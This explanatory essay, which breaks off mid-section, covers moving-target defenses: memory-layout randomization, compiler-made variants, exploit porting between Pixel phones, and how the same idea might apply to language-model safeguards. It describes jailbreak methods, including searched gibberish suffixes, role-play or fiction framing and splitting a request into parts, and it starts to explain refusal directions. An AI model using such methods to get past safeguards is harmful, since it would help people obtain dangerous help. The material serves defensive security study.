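# Defender diversification and moving-target defenses against transferable exploits

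## Why identical copies favour the attacker

Defender diversification means giving different copies, users or deployments of a system different versions of its protection, so that an attack developed against one fails against the others. A moving-target defense changes the protection over time, so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. Operating systems use the idea when they randomize where a program is loaded in memory. Film studios have used it in copy protection, and game companies have used it against cheating software. Researchers have begun to ask whether it could help protect large language models, where an attack prompt that works for one person will often work for everyone who copies it.

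In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its protection should prevent, and an exploit is a working method for using that flaw. Finding the flaw and building the exploit can take weeks, but reusing the exploit takes almost no effort if it transfers, meaning that it works on a second target without being rebuilt. A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one exploit works on all of them.

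Larsen, Homescu and colleagues point out in *SoK*, a 2014 survey of automated software diversity, that identical copies of a program are cheap to make, run the same way everywhere and are simple to distribute, which gives software companies good reasons to create monocultures. But uniformity, they write, "creates economies of scale for attackers, too", because an attacker can download the same copy, probe it at home for as long as they like, and use what they find against every system that runs the program.

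### What it costs to reach every copy

A small model makes the point exact. Suppose that a first exploit costs the attacker C hours of work. The defender has split the population into K variants, versions that serve legitimate users alike but differ in ways an exploit may depend on. Adapting the exploit to each further variant costs a hours. Reaching all of them then costs

C + (K − 1)a.

In a monoculture there is only one variant (K = 1), so an attacker who spends C hours developing an exploit can use it on every copy, whether there are ten or ten million. Suppose instead that K = 1,000 and C = 100 hours. If adapting the exploit to each additional variant takes one hour, the total is 100 + 999 × 1 = 1,099 hours, about half a year's work for one person. If each adaptation takes 50 hours, the total is 100 + 999 × 50 = 50,050 hours, or about 25 years. Diversification therefore adds a lot of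 work for the attacker only if each adaptation takes a long time.

An attacker with 200 hours uses 100 of them to develop the first exploit. The remaining 100 hours are enough to adapt it to 100 more variants if each adaptation takes one hour (a = 1), but only two if each takes 50 (a = 50).

The formula leaves out how many copies share a variant, which can matter a lot. If a million users are spread over 1,000 variants, each variant covers 1,000 people. Even at a = 50, the attacker's 50,050 hours come to about three minutes per victim, which may still be profitable for a thief. If every user has a separate variant, the attacker must spend 50 hours on each victim, and hardly any mass attack would be profitable.

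Whether a is nearer 1 or 50 depends mostly on whether the exploit relies on something the defender changed. Larsen and colleagues judge that adapting an attack is impractical in most cases, because the attacker has to repeat the effort for each version. But their survey also describes an attack that reads the target program's code while the program runs and assembles a payload to fit. Against an attack like that, a depends only on computing time, and a thousand variants are little better than one. Treating a as a constant also overstates the defender's advantage, since an attacker who has adapted an exploit forty times by hand has probably automated the work.

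### Early work and the monoculture dispute

The idea of artificial diversity dates from the early 1990s. In 1993 Frederick Cohen, an early researcher of computer viruses, proposed that programs should change their form automatically while doing the same work, so that an attacker could not count on finding the same code twice. In 1997 Stephanie Forrest, Anil Somayaji and David Ackley argued that a single disease seldom kills off a genetically varied population, but that computers lacked comparable protection. Adoption came much later, and Larsen and colleagues think that compiler-made diversity became practical only once the internet could deliver an individual build to each customer and cloud computing could produce all those builds.

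In 2003, Daniel Geer and six co-authors published a report on the security cost of Microsoft's dominance. They argued that if nearly every desktop computer runs one operating system, one flaw endangers nearly all of them. Critics pointed out that the trade association behind the report, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, was a longtime opponent of Microsoft. The stronger objections are that an organization running several operating systems pays more for training, support and repairs, and that it has several sets of flaws, so an intruder who needs a foothold on any one machine can attack the weakest.

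Replacing one operating system with four raises K only to 4. An exploit for one is normally useless against another, so a is about as large as C, and the attacker's work rises from 100 hours to 400, a real but modest gain for the defender. Automated diversification raises K to thousands or millions, but nobody can be sure of a in advance.

### Language models and universal jailbreaks

A hosted language model, which runs on its developer's servers and is available to customers through a website or programming interface, is close to a monoculture. Developers offer different products and access tiers, but within a tier every account normally uses the same model behind the same protections. Attackers cannot get their own copy of the model, but practising on an ordinary account is nearly as good, except that the developer may be watching.

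Several layers of safeguards surround such a model. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests and may add written rules to the standing instructions it receives with each conversation. Guard models, which are separate and usually smaller classifiers, check what the user sends and what the model produces, and can block either. Other systems search past traffic for patterns of misuse, and the developer can close accounts or keep some abilities for vetted customers. Anthropic published *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) after a reported bypass had led the US government to restrict the model. The document describes the combination of safeguards as defense in depth, meaning that no layer is perfect alone but together they make misuse very difficult. Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests its safety margin.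 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar combination of training, blocking and monitoring.

A jailbreak is an exploit against these safeguards, and jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unblock. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unblock a specific harmful behavior, and universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that each "unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviors". The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing, uses "universal jailbreak" for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests to a given model. Together, these definitions describe a universal jailbreak as one prompting strategy that gets past a model's safeguards on most or all harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattack.

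A "universal" jailbreak here is one that works across requests, and it may or may not transfer to another company's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, worry about universal jailbreaks that do transfer across vendors, partly because a researcher who reports one to the first vendor may have signed an agreement that does not clearly permit warning the second.

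The cost model applies to requests as well as copies. Let K be the number of different harmful requests that an attacker needs answered. Narrow jailbreaks require some new work for each request, so a may be large, while a universal jailbreak brings a close to zero. Companies have begun to draft scales for grading jailbreaks, and these score how widely a jailbreak works as a separate dimension. Anthropic calls this breadth. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it scope and scores it from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the top mark goes to a jailbreak that works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign.

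Published figures for C vary widely. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. For two leading systems released six months apart, its experts took ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in the first, using a publicly known technique, and over seven hours in the second, using a new one. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that universal jailbreaks for two of four leading models cost under $300 each to find, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. But a few days later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, wrote that someone had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol.

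Suppose, optimistically, that a developer had 1,000 variants and that each took as much work to break as the first. If the first took seven hours, breaking them all would take 7,000 hours. If it took ten minutes, breaking them all would take about 167 hours, or a month of office hours. Diversification multiplies the strength of a protection, so it adds little when the protection is weak.

One advantage of a monoculture is that the developer can repair a single system for everyone at once, as the Fable 5 episode illustrates. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. With a thousand different variants in service, somebody would have to check that the repair works on each.

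### Attackers who need one success and attackers who need many

The security saying that a defender has to be right every time and an attacker only once is true of some attackers but not others. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, uses a version of it, that an attacker needs just one path through, to explain why published attacks outnumber published defenses. One success is enough for an intruder who wants a foothold on any machine in a company, or for someone who wants a screenshot of a chatbot being offensive. A worm writer needs thousands, and so does a seller of game cheats, whose product has to keep working for all the customers. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon needs a long run of correct answers, because the project has many steps and a gap in any of them may make it fail.

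Suppose that one attempt in 100 gets past the safeguards, and that each attempt carries a one-in-1,000 chance of getting the attacker caught and shut out. An attacker who needs one success will make about 100 attempts on average, and an attacker who needs 20 will make about 2,000. The chance of lasting through 100 attempts is about 90%, but the chance of lasting through 2,000 is about 14%. A safeguard that barely hinders an attacker who needs one success can therefore be a serious obstacle to one who needs many.

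A universal jailbreak removes that obstacle, because after the first success the other nineteen take almost no extra effort. This is the main reason to fear it more than other jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work with the leading laboratories, Xander Davies contrasts a model that once said something toxic with a "recipe" that keeps producing accurate harmful information over the many exchanges that a harmful process requires. Anthropic makes a related point in its severity scale, that when harm depends on completing several steps, a broader technique is more likely to cover all of them.

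How much diversification helps depends on the attacker's goal. An intruder who will settle for any machine can build an exploit for one variant and search for a machine running it. The same exploit is unlikely to work against a particular machine whose variant the intruder doesn't know. Diversification helps most against an attacker who needs to compromise many machines, because each new variant requires another exploit.

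### What a defender can vary

Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) describe moving-target defenses as changes to a system's exposed surface in space, time or both. Spatial changes create variation between copies by giving each machine, customer or deployment its own variant to keep. This raises K, and also raises a if the defender has chosen well.

In the usual software case, the attacker is a stranger who cannot see the victim's copy. With copy protection and game cheating, however, the attacker owns the copy and can study it without limit. Someone misusing a language model is in a similar position, because they are the user the safeguard is meant to stop. Giving that user a private variant does not prevent a patient search for its weak points, but it can stop any jailbreak they find from working for other people. People who lack the skill to find their own would then be unable to copy a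 working one from a forum.

Defenders can vary software over time by replacing the variant on a schedule or at some event, such as each time a program starts. The attacker must then adapt the exploit after every change. If the variant changes weekly and adapting the exploit takes one hour, the attacker loses an hour a week. If it takes 50 hours, one person working a 40-hour week cannot finish before the next change.

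A defender can also stack several protections that work differently, so that an exploit has to get past all of them. This needs no randomness or secret, and every user can have the same stack. Its effect is mainly on C and depends on how often two layers let the same input through (co-failure), since five filters that all miss the same trick protect about as well as one.

Attackers build exploits largely by trial and error, which goes quickly when each trial gives a clear result. If a game company detects a cheat today but waits a month to ban the cheaters, its protection is unchanged, but the cheat's author can no longer tell which change exposed the cheat. Withholding feedback this way raises both C and a. It also has a disadvantage for honest users, who may want to know why the system blocked them. Anthropic, for instance, tells Fable 5 users when it has blocked a request and passes the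 request to a less capable model.

### The variant as a key

Keeping things from an attacker may sound like what security engineers call, with some contempt, security through obscurity. The usual test for telling the two apart goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote on military ciphers in 1883. Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about its design, as long as the key remains secret. A key is easier to protect because it is short, few people need it, and it is free to replace, while a design has to be known by many people, eventually leaks, and is slow and expensive to replace.

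Diversification follows Kerckhoffs's principle when the variant serves as the key. The defender can publish the whole method of generating variants and keep secret only the random draw that produced each one. In LLM salting, for example, the key would be the small alteration made to each deployment of a model. The principle also explains why security researchers test defenses against adaptive attackers, who know the design and build the attack around it. If a defense fails once the attacker knows its design, it depended on keeping that design secret, and every copy is vulnerable.

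Larsen and colleagues compare diversity to cryptography. Both give probabilistic protection, so an attack can succeed by a lucky guess, and only high entropy makes that unlikely. Entropy here is the number of bits an attacker must guess to identify the target's variant, and n bits allow 2ⁿ variants. The 1,000 variants in the worked example amount to about 10 bits, so a blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries. A modern cipher key commonly has 128 bits or more.

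The analogy with ciphers is limited because cipher designers try to ensure that using a cipher reveals nothing about its key, whereas programmers did not write ordinary software with that goal. Address-space layout randomization, which loads a program's parts at unpredictable memory addresses, has a public design and a secret random layout, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends. In its common form, however, a single leaked address is enough to reveal where everything else in the same segment lies.

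## Randomized memory layouts and compiled variants

A running program keeps its instructions and data in memory, where every byte has a numbered address. Many exploits start from a memory-corruption flaw, a programming mistake that lets outside input overwrite memory it shouldn't. The textbook example is a buffer overflow. A programmer reserves 64 bytes for a line of text but forgets to check the length, so a longer line overwrites whatever is next to it in memory. That often includes a return address, which marks the instruction where the program will resume once the current task ends. An attacker who overwrites the return address can control which instructions the program runs next.

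To use that power, the attacker has to know where something useful is in memory. Early exploits pointed to instructions that the attacker had sent along with the oversized input. Operating systems blocked this by making each part of memory either writable or executable but not both, so exploit writers turned to code that the program already contains. Some exploits jump to a complete library function, while others chain together short fragments of code, called gadgets, a technique known as return-oriented programming. *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity* (Homescu, Jackson and colleagues, 2015) cites a Microsoft review of attacks on its products between 2012 and 2014, in which the great majority of exploits that got past the writable-or-executable rule used this technique. In a monoculture, gadgets are easy to locate because each one has the same address in the attacker's copy as in everyone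 else's.

### Guessing a 16-bit secret

Address-space layout randomization (ASLR) makes a program's memory addresses unpredictable. The PaX project released an early version for Linux in 2001. Each time a program starts, PaX applies a separate random offset to each of three memory areas: the program's own code and data, the area that holds shared libraries, and the stack, which is the working memory for tasks in progress. An exploit written for the unshifted layout sends the program to the wrong place, and the program usually crashes.

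A 32-bit processor limits how much the system can randomize memory addresses. Twelve of the 32 address bits give a position within a memory page, the smallest block the system allocates, and the system cannot vary them. PaX also left the top four bits fixed so that programs could still get large contiguous stretches of memory. That leaves 16 random bits for the libraries, or 65,536 possible positions.

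Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, worked out how long an attacker needs to find the right one by guessing. Suppose first that the layout stays fixed. Each wrong guess rules out one position, and the right one is equally likely to turn up at any point in the search, so the average number of tries is

(1 + 2 + … + 65,536) / 65,536 = 65,537 / 2 ≈ 32,768.

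If the defender redraws the layout after every try, earlier failures no longer rule anything out, so each try succeeds with probability 1/65,536 and the attacker needs 65,536 tries on average. For n bits of entropy, the average is about 2ⁿ⁻¹ tries against a fixed layout and 2ⁿ against one redrawn after every try. Redrawing as often as possible therefore doubles the average number of tries, as would adding one bit of entropy.

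Redrawing the layout before every try also helps the defender when the attacker is unlucky. After 65,536 tries, an attacker facing a fixed layout has certainly succeeded, while an attacker facing a redrawn one still has a 37% chance of having failed every time. But the gain is small, and a defender who can add even two random bits to the layout does better that way than by redrawing.

### The 216-second attack

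Shacham and colleagues then tried the attack on the Apache web server. The version they used had no known overflow, so they added one modelled on a flaw in an Oracle module. Apache handles connections in child processes, and when one crashes, its parent starts another with the same layout, so the attackers had the easier task of guessing a fixed layout. They could recognize a correct guess because the connection hung for 16 seconds instead of closing at once. In ten trials between two machines on a local network, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds to gain control of the server, with an average of 216. The researchers concluded that on 32-bit machines the only benefit of this kind of randomization was "a small slowdown in worm propagation speed".

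Shacham and colleagues succeeded partly because they never had to guess a stack address. PaX also gave the stack 24 random bits, and earlier attacks of this type had needed to find both offsets. That means guessing 40 bits if both guesses have to be right at once, or about 25 if the attacker can find the offsets one after the other. Shacham and colleagues noticed that Apache had already left a pointer to the attacker's input on the stack, and they used that instead.

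People who worked on PaX and related projects disliked the paper. Eren (2004), in *Re: Re: On the Effectiveness of Address Space Randomization*, a mailing-list message, reproduces the complaints of a developer of grsecurity, a set of security patches for Linux, who posted as "spender". He called the paper an attack on a straw man. The researchers had picked a server whose stack happened to spare them 24 bits, attacked it over a local network where connecting is about 100 times faster than over the internet, and allowed it 150 simultaneous connections, which few other servers would permit. (Eren himself thought that the trick was four years old.)

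The developer also thought that Shacham and colleagues had dismissed crash monitoring too quickly. They had argued that if a monitor shuts the server down after suspicious crashes, anyone can take the server offline by causing crashes, and that blocking the sender is useless against an attacker with thousands of hijacked machines. He replied that a monitor needs fewer than five crashes to recognize such an attack, and that the record of a single crash may show the administrator the flaw the attacker had hoped to keep private.

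Sixteen bits of randomization would still be weak if attacks ran more slowly over the internet. Even if everything took 100 times as long, the 216-second attack would take six hours, which is still practical. Monitoring is a stronger argument for 16 bits, because an attack that causes more than 30,000 crashes is easy to notice. But this assumes that someone is watching and can accept the consequences of responding.

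### What 64-bit systems changed

Shacham and colleagues mainly recommended moving to 64-bit processors, where they expected at least 40 random bits, too many to search over a network without anyone noticing. Actual systems provide fewer. *The Illusion of Randomness* (2024), a study of Linux, Windows and macOS, estimated entropy from millions of recorded addresses and put most regions of a Linux program at about 28.8 bits. At the study's reference speed of 300 tries a second, an attacker can search 15 bits in about two minutes, 20 bits in about an hour and 30 bits in 41 days. Searching 28.8 bits would take almost 19 days and crash the program hundreds of times a second throughout.

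These gains are easy to lose by accident. Linux 5.18 introduced a faster way to handle memory in large blocks, which had the side effect of letting big shared libraries start at far fewer addresses. Their entropy fell from 28.8 bits to 19, which an attacker can search in about half an hour. Windows and macOS randomize some areas only when the computer starts, so a hostile program already on the machine can find the libraries' addresses and use them to attack other programs. On an M1 Mac, at most 16 bits varied in the addresses chosen at startup, the same number that PaX randomized for libraries in 2004.

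Even many random bits give little protection if an attacker can do better than guess. *Poking Holes in Information Hiding* (Oikonomopoulos, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2016) studied defenses that hide sensitive data at a random place in a 64-bit program's memory. Its attack is for an attacker who can read and write memory but does not know where to look. The attacker makes a server try to reserve blocks of various sizes and records which attempts succeed. This reveals the size of the largest empty stretch, and so where the hidden data begins or ends. Each attempt halves the range of possible sizes, so about 28 attempts can replace the 134 million guesses that a 28-bit secret would need on average, with few or no crashes for a monitor to notice.

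### One leaked address

Attackers can often calculate a function's address from a leaked one instead of searching for it. ASLR shifts a library as a single block, so the distances between its functions stay the same in every copy. Suppose function A is always 5,000 bytes from the start of a library and function B is always 90,000 bytes from it. If an attacker learns that A is at address 4,101,000, the library must start at 4,096,000 and B must be at 4,186,000. A program's memory contains many such addresses, and a flaw that leaks a few bytes of it can expose one. By 2016 these flaws were so common that Oikonomopoulos and colleagues no longer counted ASLR as a strong defense by itself.

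Researchers tried to limit the damage with fine-grained randomization, which moves functions, blocks of code or even individual instructions separately, so that knowing the address of one piece reveals little about where the others are. Snow, Davi and colleagues (2013) got around this in *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* by using the same leak repeatedly. Their attack starts from one code address and reads the page of memory around it, then follows that page's references to other pages and reads those too. Because it follows only the program's own references, it avoids the crashes that blind probing causes. A small compiler inside the attack then turns the gadgets it has found into the tailored payload that Larsen and colleagues describe.

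Finer shuffling helps little here, because the attacker reads the code after the defender has shuffled it. The defender has to stop the attacker from reading the code, or move everything again before the attacker can use what they have read. Redrawing the layout can be worth far more than one bit, as Shacham and colleagues acknowledged, but only if the time between redraws is shorter than the attack. However, they judged it infeasible to re-randomize a C program while it was running. A running program has addresses stored throughout its memory, and each would need correcting.

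### A region that stopped moving

The kernel, the core of the operating system, also has a randomized location. An attacker who has taken over one app on a phone has to get past the kernel to control the rest. In November 2025 Google Project Zero, a team that searches for undiscovered flaws, reported a gap in the kernel's randomization on 64-bit Arm processors, the kind in most phones. The kernel keeps a region called the linear map, which contains all of the machine's physical memory in order, and Linux no longer randomizes where this region starts. On Google's Pixel phones, the startup software also places the kernel at the same spot in physical memory every time. Anyone can therefore calculate a fixed address for any piece of the kernel's data on these phones, without knowing the kernel's usual address, which still changes at each startup.

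The data at the fixed address is writable. The code there is not executable, so an attacker cannot use it for gadgets, but Project Zero notes that kernel attackers more often want to read and change data than to run code of their own. Phones that vary the kernel's physical position, such as Samsung's S25, are better protected but not safe. On a Samsung S23, the team ran a program that claimed about five gigabytes of memory, restarted the phone, and repeated this 100 times. The program received some of the same physical pages every time. An attacker could therefore place data of their choice at a kernel address they knew in advance, at least on a recently restarted phone.

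Linux developers had knowingly given up randomizing the linear map's address on Arm. Linux can accept additional memory while a machine is running, and the linear map needs room for it. Android uses this ability for virtual machines, but its kernel has only 39-bit addresses, so space is short. The kernel therefore starts the map at the lowest possible address in case up to 256 gigabytes of memory should appear. In practice the map had not moved for some time when Deacon (2025), who maintains the Arm part of Linux, accepted the patch *arm64/mm: Remove randomization of the linear map*, which deleted the randomization.

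When Project Zero reported the fixed map to the Linux kernel team and the fixed kernel position to the Pixel team, both replied that this was intended behavior. There is a reasonable case for their view, since Project Zero itself had written three years earlier that kernel randomization no longer worked against an attacker already on the machine, because hardware side channels, such as timing differences, can reveal the address. But Project Zero now considered this view too fatalistic. Linux could support both added memory and a randomized map if somebody did the engineering. Randomization still hinders remote attacks, and neither Project Zero nor Google's threat-intelligence group had seen real attackers use a hardware side channel to find the kernel on Android. The absence of such attacks seems to me the strongest evidence on either side, since it suggests that hiding the address was still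 hindering attackers.

In June 2026 the maintainers accepted patches that remove the writable copy of the kernel's data from the linear map (Deacon, 2026, *Re: arm64: Unmap linear alias of kernel data/bss*). The map still starts at a predictable address, but an attacker should no longer find that data there.

Project Zero used the fixed address in an exploit chain for the Pixel 9 that it published in 2026. The chain began with a flaw in a Dolby audio decoder, which an attacker could trigger without the owner touching the phone, then used a flaw in a video chip's driver to write 2,144 bytes into kernel memory. The usual next step would have been to learn the kernel's random address or find a suitable object to corrupt without it. The researcher expected that to be tedious and aimed at the fixed address instead, which Project Zero says made the exploit much simpler and probably more reliable.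 One later step needed the kernel's real address, which the researcher got by reading memory through the fixed region. Fixes for the driver became available on January 5, 2026.

### Variants made by a compiler

ASLR moves the parts of a program around in memory without changing them, whereas a diversifying compiler changes the parts themselves. Any compiler can translate the same source code into many equivalent sequences of machine instructions, and it normally picks a fast one. A diversifying compiler makes some of these choices at random.

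Larsen and colleagues catalogue what software diversification can vary. At the smallest scale, it can replace an instruction with an equivalent one, reorder independent instructions, or insert instructions that do nothing. It can also shuffle blocks of code and whole functions, split or merge functions, and rearrange variables in memory. A few schemes scramble the program's instructions with a random key and unscramble each one just before it runs.

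The developer can randomize a program while compiling or linking it, before distribution. Each customer then downloads a different file, and the developer has to produce them all. Alternatively, the customer's computer can randomize the program when installing, loading or running it. Everyone then downloads the same file and the users' computers share the work, but malware or the users themselves can switch the process off. A user who wants to tamper with the program can also study the file before the computer randomizes it. Rewriting the installed file also breaks its digital signature, which ASLR avoids by changing only the copy in memory.

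The developers of each scheme measured its slowdown themselves, on different benchmarks, so the figures that Larsen and colleagues collected are only roughly comparable.

| What the scheme randomizes | When | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Base addresses (ASLR) | Loading | 9% on 32-bit, 2% on 64-bit |
| Do-nothing instructions, fewer in the busiest code | Compiling | 1% |
| Order of code blocks | Installing and loading | 4.6% |
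| Location of every instruction | Installing and running | 13–16% |
| Encoding of instructions, on a web server | Loading and running | 62% |
| Code that a browser generates from JavaScript | Running | 250% |

Schemes applied before distribution generally add 1% to 11% overhead. Larsen and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will not widely adopt a protection with more than 5–10% overhead. By that estimate, the schemes in the last three rows would not be widely adopted.

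Homescu and colleagues built one of the more complete systems by modifying LLVM, a widely used compiler, to insert a do-nothing instruction before each real instruction with 50% probability. They built 25 variants of each program in a standard benchmark suite. The average slowdown was 5%, although one program ran 23% slower. To measure the protection, they counted the gadgets that survived, meaning the useful code fragments that were at the same position in the variant as in the original. Fewer than 4% survived when the compiler inserted an instruction every time, and inserting them with 50% probability was almost as effective.

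Homescu and colleagues counted surviving gadgets because they did not trust entropy alone. A compiler could insert a million do-nothing instructions just before a gadget and so create an enormous number of variants. But an attacker who jumped to the gadget's old address would land in the padding, and the processor would run harmlessly through it into the gadget. They also compared 30 variants and found gadgets that survived in many of them, clustered at the start and end of the program, which they traced to C's standard startup code. An exploit built only from these shared gadgets would transfer between variants, even if the defender ran two of them side by side and compared the results.

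At Amazon's cloud prices in April 2013, compiling a million variants of the Firefox browser cost about $7,000 to $13,500, depending on the type of machine. Users downloaded Firefox 4 more than seven million times in its first 24 hours, so a separate build for each download would have cost about $49,000 at the lowest rate, or 0.7 cents a copy. Developers also have to match patches and crash reports to the right variant, which they can do by recording the random seed used for each build.

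The protection depends on keeping that seed and the finished program secret from the attacker. A compiled variant also keeps its layout until somebody replaces it, so whatever leaks stays useful for longer than under ASLR. Shacham and colleagues saw this as the main weakness of randomizing at compile time, which they otherwise preferred because it can be much finer-grained. For instance, any user of a shared computer can read its libraries, and so can anyone who breaks into one program on it.

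### From the Pixel 9 to the Pixel 10

Phone makers produce variants unintentionally because each new model has different chips and differently built software. Google Project Zero tried to port its Pixel 9 exploit chain to the Pixel 10, which gives a rare look at how much work it takes to adapt an exploit.

The Dolby half was fairly easy to adapt to the Pixel 10. Most of the changes replaced offsets calculated for the Pixel 9's version of the library with those for the Pixel 10's. The only real difficulty was that the new phone protects return addresses differently, so a function the old exploit had overwritten was no longer available. After some trial and error, the researchers found another they could overwrite without disturbing the decoder.

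The kernel half did not transfer, because the Pixel 10 lacks that video chip and its driver. It has a different chip with a new driver, apparently from the same developers. Two researchers examined the new driver for two hours and found a flaw that gave an app access to the kernel's entire memory. They needed only five lines of code to read and change the kernel, and they wrote the full exploit in less than a day. The Pixel places the kernel at a fixed physical position, which helped again because the researchers knew exactly how far the kernel was from the driver's memory.

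In the cost model, the decoder exploit took little effort to adapt, so *a* was low. The kernel exploit had to be built from nothing, so *a* was as large as C, the effort of building the original, but C was about a day. The researchers were unusually skilled and had broken this kind of driver before, so others would have needed longer. But some of the routine work is getting easier for everyone. For the Pixel 9 chain, a researcher had Google's Gemini model write a tedious file of supporting code, which worked after four or five rounds of corrections.

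Compiler-made variants would have hindered the decoder exploit more than the new phone did. The researchers could calculate the new positions because they could examine the Pixel 10's library. If every phone had its own build, they would have had to obtain the victim's copy or leak its layout first. Variants would have hindered the driver exploit less, because the flaw let an app read the kernel as well as change it, and an attacker who can read a variant can adapt to it.

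## Flaws in the implementation and flaws in what the system accepts

Diversification also fails against an exploit that works whatever the differences between copies, even if the attacker can't read the victim's copy. No amount of randomness stops such an exploit, and the argument for this takes four steps:

1. All variants must behave alike for legitimate users, or some of those users would get a broken product.
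2. Some exploits use only behavior that all variants share.
3. An exploit of that kind works on every variant, so adapting it costs nothing (*a* = 0 in the cost model).
4. Diversification can therefore stop only exploits that depend on something the defender varied.

Diversification can stop at most the exploits that depend on a detail it varies, and even these may still succeed if the attacker guesses or leaks that detail.

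### Diversity as an unreliable type checker

Pucella and Schneider (2006), in *Independence From Obfuscation*, turned this argument into definitions. They start with a program, a public method for rewriting it and a set of secret keys, each of which produces one variant. A variant's behavior is the sequence of inputs it reads and outputs it produces, regardless of where it keeps its data in memory. A resistable attack is an input that makes one variant behave in a way that some other variant cannot. An input that has the same effect on every variant, however harmful, is an interface attack. It exploits behavior the programmers intended, perhaps unwisely. Pucella and Schneider call mechanically generated diversity "useless against interface attacks".

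One example is a toy program that writes the number 42 into whichever slot of an array the user picks. The program doesn't check that the slot is inside the array, so a user who picks the position just before it overwrites the variable stored there. If a variant adds padding between variables or shuffles their order, the same input overwrites the padding or a different variable. The input is a resistable attack because the variants behave differently when given it.

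Some languages, such as Java, would stop that input every time, because they check each array access and halt the program if it falls outside the array. This check is part of strong typing. Pucella and Schneider describe diversity as probabilistic type checking, in which an illegal operation halts the program with probability p and goes through with probability 1 − p. With 16-bit address randomization, p is 65,535/65,536, or about 0.99998, for each blind guess. If the attacker has learned the right address from a leak, p is close to 0. For an interface attack, p is exactly 0, because the program never does anything illegal.

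Pucella and Schneider prove that, for a fixed set of keys, a defender can stop every resistable attack and nothing else by running all the variants side by side on the same input, pausing them before each output, and halting everything if they disagree. Adding a key never lets a previously stopped attack through, and may catch new ones. Running n variants takes about n times the memory. A defender who runs only one randomly chosen variant avoids the extra memory use but relies on p.

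They also prove that strong typing stops every resistable attack on the kind of memory shuffling they studied, along with some harmless inputs. For instance, if a program reads past the end of an array and then ignores what it read, strong typing halts it even though the variants all give the same output. Strong typing is therefore the stricter protection, but diversity also works on old programs in languages like C, and checking every array access can be slow. Larsen and colleagues are more enthusiastic about diversity. They judge that making details unpredictable is in most cases as effective as restricting what an attacker can do with them. However, an interface attack doesn't require the attacker to predict anything.

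The definition of a resistable attack has a gap, because an attack can affect each variant differently and still harm them all. In 2014 the Heartbleed flaw let anyone read a stretch of a web server's memory next to their own message. Each variant would send back different bytes, so a system that ran variants side by side and compared their outputs would halt. A variant running alone would still leak any passwords in that memory. Pucella and Schneider also do not determine p, which depends on how much the variants differ and how well an attack tolerates the differences, and they expected it to be hard to measure.

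### Four test cases

Diversification can stop one exploit of a buffer overflow but not another. To take control of a server by sending it an over-long line of text, an attacker has to know how far the return address is from the buffer and what to write there. Both can differ between variants, so diversification can resist this attack. But an attacker who just wants the server offline may need only a long enough line, which could crash almost every variant.

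**SQL injection.** Many websites look things up by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a query written in SQL, a standard database language. If the site handles that text carelessly, a visitor can type a command where a name should go, and the database will carry it out. A site can block this by attaching a secret random number to every keyword in its own queries and having a filter in front of the database reject keywords without it. The visitor's command then fails on any site whose number they don't know. Although SQL is an interface that every database of that type is meant to obey, the site can change it without inconveniencing visitors because they never needed to write SQL. The random keywords don't help against a visitor who changes the order number in a web address from 1041 to 1042 and sees a stranger's order.

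An online shop's checkout program multiplies each price by the quantity but doesn't reject negative quantities. A customer who orders a €900 laptop and minus eight pairs of €100 headphones is charged €100. A compiler can turn this program into a million variants, and every one will charge €100. Pucella and Schneider point out that without an independent specification, nothing distinguishes an interface attack from ordinary input. One way to get something like a specification is to have a second team write the checkout from the same description. That team might include the missing check, and the two programs would then handle this order differently. Diversity can catch a mistake in what the system accepts if people wrote the variants independently, but compiler-generated variants reproduce the mistake.

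A phishing page tricks someone into typing their password, which the attacker then uses to log in on the real site. All the software works as designed, so varying it doesn't prevent the attack. Some banks tried varying what customers saw instead, by having each customer choose a personal picture that the real login page would show and a mass-produced fake would not. This defense can work only if the customer notices that the picture is missing.

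In the SQL and phishing cases, the defender gained something by finding a part of the interface that honest users could do without or would accept in different forms. For language models, those parts are much harder to identify.

### Two kinds of jailbreak

A chatbot accepts any text, so every jailbreak uses the intended interface. But jailbreaks vary in how much they depend on a particular model's details. Some attackers use software to search for a short string, usually gibberish, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The search usually relies on the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and exploits how that model happens to react to strange text. Honest users don't need a model to react to gibberish in a particular way, so a developer could in principle make each variant react differently.

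Other jailbreaks are written in ordinary language. An attacker may ask the model to play a character, present the request as fiction or research, or split it into questions that each look harmless. Xu and colleagues attribute the success of these strategies to "universal tendencies" of language models to be helpful and follow instructions. They contrast the strategies with attacks on weaknesses of particular models, such as poor handling of some languages. A developer can't remove the abilities that the strategies use, because legitimate users need them to write villains in novels or get answers to narrow chemistry questions.

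On this account, gibberish suffixes are like memory exploits, which rely on flaws in the implementation, and role-play is like ordering a negative number of headphones, which relies on a flaw in what the system accepts. Experiments on how models refuse and on which jailbreaks transfer only partly support this.

### The refusal direction

As a model reads a prompt, each layer of its network turns the text into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. One can think of the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal in that space. They took the average activations for a set of harmful prompts and subtracted the average for a set of harmless ones:

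refusal direction = average(harmful prompts) − average(harmless prompts).

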